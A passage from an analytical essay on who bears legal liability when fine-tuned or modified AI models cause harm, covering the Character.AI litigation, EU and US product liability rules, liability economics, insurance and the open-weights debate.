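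The court treated Character.AI as a product for claims about the app's design, such as the lack of age checks and the chatbots' human mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. It also declined, at that stage, to rule that the model's output was constitutionally protected speech.

Fine-tuning is hard to place on either side of this line because it is a design choice that changes the model's words. A victim would have a stronger case challenging the decision to remove refusals or skip safety tests than challenging any particular sentence. Critics doubt the ruling itself. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, attributes it partly to the judge's uncertainty about new technology.

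No trial tested these theories. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case in January 2026 after the parties agreed to settle, and gave them 90 days to finalise the terms or reopen it. Clare Duffy of CNN reported that the agreement also covered Google and the founders, and that the defendants had settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not available.

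Garcia's lawyer called the ruling against Google historic, and Google denied having made any component of the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The ruling is a trial court's preliminary decision, so other courts may find its reasoning persuasive but do not have to follow it.

### Newer lawsuits and bills

Later lawsuits have mostly concerned companies' own chatbots. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in a single week in October 2026, and private plaintiffs filed five more complaints. In a separate case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the company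 could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. A ruling could clarify what AI developers owe to strangers whom users harm, but it would not settle how to divide responsibility for a modified model.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim. A business that deploys another company's system and substantially modifies it could be liable as if it were the developer. This resembles the EU's approach. The bill would remove much of the uncertainty about whether AI is a product, but parties would then dispute which modifications are substantial.

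Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a later bipartisan push to hold both makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable. A rule covering users could also apply to fine-tuners, even if it did not mention them.

### Four cases

The next table shows how the EU Directive and American law apply to four ways a modified model might injure someone, assuming that the new EU rules cover both companies and that the victim can prove causation.

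| What happened | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A fine-tuner removed the safeguards on purpose | The fine-tuner pays; the base developer does only if the original model was defective | The fine-tuner probably pays; the base developer has a strong defence in some states |
| Harmless tuning weakened the safeguards | The fine-tuner pays, however careful it was, unless nobody could have discovered the problem | The fine-tuner pays if it was careless, or if the model counts as a defective product |
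| A flaw in the base model appeared only after tuning | The fine-tuner pays; the base developer may also owe the full sum | Depends on whether the base model was itself defective |
| An anonymous hobbyist published the model | Often nobody pays, unless a business used it | The hobbyist pays if the victim can find them and prove negligence |

Suppose a company deliberately trains the refusals out of an open-weight model and sells it as an unrestricted companion, which then encourages a user to harm himself. In the EU, the company counts as the manufacturer, and it cannot make an unsafe product safe by adding a warning label. In the US, the user's family can argue that removing the refusals was careless and made the product's design defective.

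The claim against the base developer is harder. The family would have to argue that a model is defective if anyone can remove its safeguards for a few dollars. Under the Directive, the maker of a defective product is no less liable when a third party also contributed to the harm. The developer could reply that the public cannot expect a safeguard that nobody knows how to build, since enough training can undo any protection inside a model. The family might then argue that the developer should have filtered its data better or kept the weights private. The law is unsettled on whether publishing weights can itself be a defect.

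**Accidental weakening.** In the earlier example of the child who received an adult's dose, the software firm had trained its model on correct letters about adults, and the model applied the same habits to children. The models in Bakman and colleagues' experiments similarly applied good advice in the wrong setting. In the EU the firm is liable even though every training example was correct. A doctor's failure to notice the mistake does not reduce what the firm owes the family.

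The base developer has a good defence if its original model gave the right dose. But if the developer hosted the fine-tuning, it may have controlled the change, in which case it cannot argue in its defence that the defect appeared later.

In an American negligence case, much would depend on what tests a reasonable firm would have run. Published experiments make it harder to call the problem unforeseeable, but they do not establish how much testing is enough. If the hospital tuned the model for its own use, the family would probably have to prove negligence, because American courts usually treat hospitals as service providers rather than product sellers.

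Suppose a company fine-tunes a model for a health app on examples that contain a few subtle errors, and the model starts giving reckless advice on many subjects. The company blames a harmful persona already present in the base model, like the one Nadaf found. The base model's developer says the model was safe until the company changed it.

An EU fine-tuner that sells an app under its own name is liable for defects in the app's components as well as in its own work. The defence that a defect lies in a part the modification did not affect is available only to those who count as manufacturers because they modified somebody else's product. Even for them, it suits cars better than neural networks. Replacing a car's brakes does not affect its airbag, but fine-tuning, including with an adapter, can alter every answer a model gives, so a court might find that no part was unaffected.

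The base developer's liability depends on whether a harmless-looking tendency in the original model was already a defect. Training several other base models on the same examples, as Schreiber and Goldstein did with insecure code, would be one useful test. If most of them stayed safe, that would support the fine-tuner's case, though a court could still decide that the fine-tuner should have noticed the problem.

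In the US, the family would have to show that the base model was itself defective, or that its developer took a substantial part in integrating it into the product. A developer that advised the fine-tuner and ran the training looks much more like a participant than one that didn't know the fine-tuner had downloaded its weights.

An anonymous hobbyist might fine-tune a model to remove its refusals, upload it to a public library for free and disappear. If the model was open source and not part of any business, the EU's exemption applies. The site that hosts the file is unlikely to be liable under the Directive either, since the rule for online platforms covers those where consumers make contracts with traders. A victim who downloaded the model may have nobody to claim from except the base developer, against whom the case is weak. Member states may compensate such victims through special schemes,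 but do not have to.

If a business uses a hobbyist's model in a product, and the model causes harm, the victim can claim compensation from the business. The business should therefore find out where a free model came from and test it before using it.

In the United States, strict liability normally applies only to commercial sellers, so a hobbyist who uploads a modified model would face a negligence claim. The victim could ask a court to order the site hosting it to identify the uploader, but the uploader may be abroad or have no money. The site might argue that federal law protects it from liability for what users upload, but courts have not settled whether that protection covers model weights.

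### What contracts can and cannot change

Companies use contracts to decide in advance who bears a loss. A supplier can use a disclaimer to refuse responsibility for a kind of harm, or a liability cap to limit what it will pay. In an indemnity, one company promises to cover another's losses. Moonshot licenses Kimi K2.5 with the MIT licence's standard disclaimer, supplying the software "as is" and excluding liability for damages. A fine-tuner that accepts these terms will find it hard to recover anything from Moonshot.

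These terms do not reduce what an EU victim can claim, because the Directive forbids companies from limiting or excluding their liability to the injured person by contract. National laws may not cap it either. In the US, someone who never accepted a licence is not normally bound by it, and courts generally do not let sellers of new products disclaim liability for physical injury. A user who did accept an app's terms may still have to go to arbitration.

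Suppose the child's damages come to €300,000 and the software firm and the base developer would each owe half, but their contract limits the base developer's share to €50,000. If the family sues the software firm, the firm pays €300,000, recovers €50,000 and bears €250,000. If the family sues the base developer, the base developer pays €300,000 and then claims €250,000 from the software firm. The family receives €300,000 in either case.

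But if the software firm is nearly bankrupt and can pay only €20,000, the base developer bears the other €280,000, regardless of the contract's terms. An indemnity is worth only what the fine-tuner or its insurer can pay, and many fine-tuners are small. Reed Smith advises companies to review their indemnities and insurance together, and to agree on who supplies safety updates and the evidence needed to defend against a claim.

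The Directive protects small software makers by letting a larger manufacturer that builds their software into its product agree not to recover its losses from them. A start-up that sells a tuned model to a hospital software company could ask for this term in its contract. Moonshot and OpenAI are too large to use the rule, so national law determines whether a similar term would protect them from a fine-tuner's claim.

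Contracts matter much more for losses the Directive does not cover. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses caused by an AI agent, and notes that the Directive covers harm to people but not lost money. If a tuned model makes a bad payment rather than giving a wrong dose, the terms the customer accepted may determine who pays.

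## Which party should bear the loss

Courts and legislators in Europe and the United States have yet to settle who pays for harm from a modified model. Economists judge liability rules largely by their effect on behaviour, because a company that expects to pay for a harm has a reason to prevent it. Compensating victims also matters, and a rule can serve one of these aims well and the other badly.

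### The cheapest way to avoid the harm

The usual economic principle is that the loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider". *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972) turned this into a test for courts. A court would decide which party was best placed to judge which precautions were worth their cost and to act on that judgment, and then make that party pay. The court would not have to evaluate the precautions itself.

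Suppose 50 companies have each fine-tuned the same base model, and each version has a 2% chance of causing a harm of 1,000,000. The base developer can cut the risk in every version to 1% by spending 100,000 once. Each fine-tuner can do the same for its own version by spending 5,000. Once either has cut a version's risk, the other cannot reduce it further.

The lower risk saves an expected 10,000 per version, or 500,000 across all 50. The base developer would spend 100,000 to achieve this and the fine-tuners would spend 250,000 in total, so the base developer is the cheaper avoider. If only one version carries the risk, the base developer would still spend 100,000 but save only 10,000. That version's fine-tuner could save the same amount for 5,000, which makes the fine-tuner the cheaper avoider. The two approaches cost the same when 20 versions carry the risk.

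Recent work on AI supply chains describes some harms that the model's developer is better placed to prevent and others that the businesses using the model are better placed to prevent. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that it is more reliable to stop a model reproducing sensitive training data once, at the model level, than to make every business that builds on it add overlapping safeguards. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that stockbrokers and investment advisers using a general AI model are better placed than its developer to prevent breaches of securities law, since they can have their own compliance teams.

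It can be hard to tell which situation applies, because no single party has all the information. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that users understand best how they will use a system, but may not know about failures that companies further up the chain have found. A developer that publishes its weights does not know how many companies have built on them.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes dividing an AI product into layers and holding whoever controls each layer liable for that layer's failures. This works for separate parts, such as a host's filter or a fine-tuner's document search, but less well for a fine-tuned model, where a failure may not belong to any single layer.

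*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that if several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that faces no liability will do too little to prevent it. That is an argument for sharing the loss when the base developer and the fine-tuner can each do safety work that the other cannot.

### Fine-tuners who cannot pay

All this assumes that the liable party can pay. A fine-tuner with assets of 200,000 can lose at most 200,000, even if it causes a harm of 1,000,000. Cutting the risk by one percentage point therefore saves it only 2,000, so it will not spend 5,000 to do it. Under strict liability, it would need assets of more than 500,000 for the precaution to save more than it costs.

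*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that parties that cannot pay for all the harm they might cause take on too many risky activities. Suppose a fine-tuner has assets of 200,000 and, without a precaution, a 2% chance of causing harm of 1,000,000. It expects to pay 2% of 200,000, or 4,000, while the expected harm is 20,000. It would launch a product that earned it 6,000, even though the product's expected harm exceeds its benefit.

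Shavell found that negligence law does somewhat better here, because a careful company owes nothing. In the example, the fine-tuner's expected liability is 2% of its assets, and spending 5,000 would remove all of it, so the spending is worthwhile if its assets exceed 250,000. Fine-tuners with between 250,000 and 500,000 therefore have a financial reason to spend the money under negligence but not under strict liability. The one with 200,000 has no such reason under either rule.

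Cheap fine-tuning adds to the number of parties with too few assets to pay for the harm they cause. If a job costs a million dollars, only companies that can raise that much will do it, and they usually have something to lose. At a few hundred dollars, students, hobbyists and new companies can do it too. The possible harm does not shrink with the cost of training, because a wrong dose injures a child just as badly whichever company trained the model. A rich company can also put a risky model into a subsidiary with few assets, which needs very little money to operate when fine-tuning is cheap.

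Base developers can also be unable to pay if the harm is large enough. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the law professor Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with assets of $5 billion that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is 1% if the developer spends $10 million on a safety programme, 0.5% if it spends $50 million, and 0.1% if it spends $200 million.

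Under strict liability, the developer does best with the cheapest programme, which costs it $60 million once the risk of losing everything is included. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives it a significant incentive to choose either of the better ones, but the figures support this only for the $50 million programme, which the developer will adopt to escape liability if courts require it. If courts require the $200 million programme instead, the developer will still do better to spend $10 million on the cheapest one and risk bankruptcy.

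### Four liability rules

The next table applies four possible rules to the 50 versions. It assumes that the base developer can pay in full and gives its weights away, so it has no contract with the fine-tuners. Under joint liability, the two parties split the cost equally, or as nearly as the fine-tuner's assets allow.

| Who is liable | All 50 versions carry the risk; each fine-tuner has 200,000 | One version does; its fine-tuner has 200,000 | One version does; its fine-tuner can pay in full |
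|---|---|---|---|
| Base developer alone | Base developer acts | Nobody acts | Nobody acts |
| Fine-tuner alone | Nobody acts | Nobody acts | Fine-tuner acts |
| Both jointly | Base developer acts | Nobody acts | Fine-tuner only breaks even |
| Both jointly, except a party that took reasonable care | Base developer acts | Nobody acts | Fine-tuner acts |

Making the base developer alone bear the loss is right if many versions share the risk and the developer can find and reduce it. Victims receive the full 1,000,000. But if the risk comes from what one fine-tuner did, that fine-tuner has no financial reason to prevent it, because the developer will pay.

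**Fine-tuner alone.** This rule works only if fine-tuners understand the risk and have enough to lose. Fine-tuners with assets of 200,000 do nothing to reduce the risk, and each victim recovers a fifth of the loss. Even 50 rich fine-tuners would spend 250,000 on what the base developer could do for 100,000. The base developer has no reason to help, much as in Laufer and colleagues' model of a weak safety rule.

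When the base developer sells access to its model, contracts can correct a rule that puts liability on the wrong party. If 50 fine-tuners were liable and had enough money to pay damages, each would pay up to 5,000 more for a base model that saved them the safety work, so the developer could spend 100,000 on that work and collect up to 250,000. If the base developer were liable instead, it could require its customers to run safety tests. Neither arrangement is possible with someone who has downloaded the weights anonymously.

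Under **joint liability**, the victim recovers everything, because the base developer covers the 800,000 that the fine-tuner cannot pay. But splitting the loss also weakens each party's incentive to prevent it. A fine-tuner that will bear half of each loss saves 1% of 500,000, or 5,000, by taking the precaution. The precaution also costs 5,000, so the fine-tuner gains nothing by taking it. Courts could avoid this by assigning a larger share of the loss to the party that could have prevented the harm more cheaply, but they would need to know which party that was.

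Shavell supports extending liability to a second party if it has assets at stake and can control the first party's actions. A host that trains the model on its own machines meets both conditions. A developer whose weights someone else has already downloaded may have assets at stake but no control over how that person acts.

**Joint liability with a defence for reasonable care** does best at prevention in the example, because either party can escape liability by taking the precautions that courts expect of it. It is worse for victims. If the base developer spends its 100,000 and each version still has a 1% risk, nobody compensates them for the remaining harm, which has an expected value of 500,000. The rule also depends on courts knowing which precautions were reasonable, a question Calabresi and Hirschoff wanted to spare them.

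Ramakrishnan suggests making carelessness easier for victims to prove. If a model does something plainly unacceptable, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, a court could infer that the developer was careless or require it to prove otherwise. Neither would apply to a plausible but mistaken diagnosis, so the patient would still have to show what the developer did wrong.

### Insurance and compensation funds

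No rule in the table would lead the fine-tuner with 200,000 to take the precaution when its version alone carries the risk, but compulsory insurance could. If the law required every fine-tuner to be insured for the full 1,000,000, the premium, leaving aside the insurer's own costs, would be 20,000 without the precaution and 10,000 with it. Spending 5,000 on the precaution would then save the fine-tuner 10,000 in premiums, and victims would receive full compensation.

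The fine-tuner would probably not buy this insurance voluntarily, because four fifths of the premium would pay for losses it would never have to bear.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows that the effect of compulsory insurance depends on whether the insurer can observe how careful its customers are. If it cannot, it has to charge careful and careless customers the same premium, so customers save nothing by being careful. Insurance then makes richer fine-tuners less careful than they would be without it. An insurer could run standard safety tests on a modified model, but those tests may miss unusual side effects, such as the privacy failures in Bakman and colleagues' experiments.

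A law could instead require fine-tuners to hold a minimum level of assets, which would be 500,000 in the example under strict liability. This would not weaken anyone's incentive to be careful, but it would exclude small companies whose products are worth more than the harm they risk. An insurance requirement would exclude fewer of them, since a business that expects to make a profit can usually borrow to pay the premium, though a hobbyist who gives a model away has no profit to borrow against.

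Some insurers already cover AI risks. HSB, part of Munich Re, launched an AI liability policy for small businesses in March 2026, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026). The insurer AIUC offers up to $50 million of cover conditional on an audit, which is one way to observe how careful the policyholder is. Other insurers are avoiding the risk, and one policy form from Berkley excludes AI altogether.

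Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, would instead require a few leading base developers to buy insurance, ideally from a specialised insurer that they own together. He works for AIUC, which has an interest in the subject, though he says it did not fund the research. He argues that insurance does least to reduce small risks and injuries to a product's own customers, because a company with an unsafe product already loses sales. He sees more potential for it to reduce catastrophes that harm outsiders. He thinks a broad, shallow mandate would be worse. Compulsory cover for thousands of fine-tuners could easily become one, because an insurer that charges a small premium cannot afford to examine each model closely.

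Neither scheme reaches an anonymous fine-tuner who ignores the law. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) suggests a fund like the American one for vaccine injuries, which makes about 60% of its awards through settlements without any finding that a vaccine caused the injury. Such a fund would help people who cannot identify or sue the fine-tuner. But if base developers paid for it through a flat levy, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one, so the fund would have to work alongside liability. The same paper borrows a rule from the law on cleaning up polluted sites, under which a company that contributed to the damage has to prove that its share is limited. Victims would then not have to work out what each company did to a model.

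### How liability changes who takes part

If the base developer alone is liable in the 50-version example, it spends 100,000 on the precaution and expects to pay another 500,000 in damages, or 12,000 per version in total. A developer that hosts fine-tuning can add this cost to its fees, but one that gives its weights away cannot. Cheap fine-tuning makes this worse, because each additional risky version adds 10,000 in expected damages and may bring in no revenue. The developer might stop publishing weights, or publish them only for weaker models.

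Hosted fine-tuning could shrink too. A host that cannot tell risky jobs from safe ones may charge every customer the same 12,000. A hospital that only wants a model to learn its letter format would then give up, and fees would rise further because the remaining customers would be riskier. This has not visibly happened yet. When OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning, it cited falling demand rather than liability.

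Large developers would cope best with liability because they can spread the cost over many customers. They would also gain if liability drove out free base models. In the earlier example of a closed model competing with a free one, the closed developer could charge at most 40. If the free model disappeared, the closed developer could charge up to 100 once tuning was free.

Ramakrishnan objects to strict developer liability mainly because it makes developers pay for all the harm their models cause without giving them all the benefit. He imagines a university that carelessly fine-tunes a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases. The university's model is worth 50,000 to patients, but the university can pay only 2,000 for a licence. A developer that expects to pay 10,000 in damages would refuse to license the model, even though the benefit is five times the expected harm. Ramakrishnan thinks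 no court would make the developer pay unless the developer had reason to suspect that the university would be careless.

He also reports the reply from Shavell and another law professor, Gabriel Weil, that governments should keep strict liability and subsidise the benefits separately. This works in theory, but the subsidy would have to be very precisely targeted. A general grant would not stop a developer from removing one useful but risky ability, because it could keep the grant and avoid the liability.

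Making only fine-tuners liable can help careless start-ups enter the market, although the usual worry is that liability will crush small firms. A rich hospital group would spend 5,000 on the precaution and expect to pay 10,000 in damages, for a total of 15,000. A start-up with only 200,000 in assets to lose would take no precaution and expect to lose 4,000, giving it a cost advantage of 11,000.

That worry is still reasonable for other costs. Defending a lawsuit may cost the start-up 50,000, a quarter of its assets, even if it wins. Hospitals may also refuse to buy from an uninsured supplier. Downstream liability may therefore deter small firms that sell to careful customers but do little to deter those that sell to the public or give their models away.

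### The argument over open weights

Some people in the industry want base developers to have no liability for what others do with their models. Ramakrishnan cites the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who argues that liability should attach to specific products built for customers' needs rather than to the underlying models. Defenders of open weights also point out that downloadable models let outsiders study safety, help organisations find flaws in their own software, and reduce the power of a few large companies. Developers cannot foresee all the uses of a general model, so they may be unable to insure against them. American courts have used a similar argument to justify the component-parts rule.

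Ramakrishnan accepts many of these benefits but calls a complete exemption indefensible. Only the developer can choose whether to publish the weights, what to remove from the training data beforehand, and how thoroughly to test what happens when someone fine-tunes the model.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill that the campaign group wants American states to adopt, would treat the developers of powerful general AI models as manufacturers, because only they have access to the training data, design choices and test results that determine whether a model is safe. Developers, deployers and those who fine-tune for resale would be jointly liable for harm from a defective model. Once the victim had been paid, they would divide the loss according to how much each had contributed to the harm. A developer would avoid liability only by proving that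 someone else changed the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the change caused the harm.

Routine fine-tuning does not count as such a change, nor does any modification the developer should have known its release would enable. Since people routinely train the refusals out of published models, an open-weight developer could almost never use this defence. It would have to argue that the model was not defective, and the bill requires courts to consider how well the model's safeguards resist removal by fine-tuning. No safeguard inside a model is sure to pass that test, so some developers would probably keep their weights private.

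The bill also voids any contract in which another company promises to cover a developer's losses. The Future of Life Institute justifies this by saying that developers use such terms to push liability onto businesses that cannot test or fix the underlying model. That is a good reason when all 50 versions share a flaw. But if only one version is dangerous, the ban stops the developer from passing the loss by contract to the fine-tuner that could have avoided it for 5,000, and a court has to estimate each party's share instead.

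Weil defends strict liability on a different ground. No known precaution would have prevented some dangerous behaviour, so a careful developer could release a very risky model and owe nothing under negligence law. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be careless, as courts have held for drugs too harmful for anyone to use. If courts agree, a reasonable-care defence would not protect a developer that published weights it knew to be dangerous. That makes the defence a better fit for open weights than strict liability, because it holds the developer liable for its own decisions, not for every version that strangers make.

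Both kinds of liability may discourage a company from looking for dangers in its model, because looking creates evidence that victims can later use against it. Ramakrishnan considers this side effect serious. The Future of Life Institute's bill is meant to counter it by requiring developers to keep test results and incident reports for six years, and by letting courts assume the worst if the records are missing. These rules discourage developers from destroying results, but do less to make them run tests whose results they would rather not have. Ramakrishnan concludes that regulators or independent experts should make sure developers investigate the risks before anyone is hurt.
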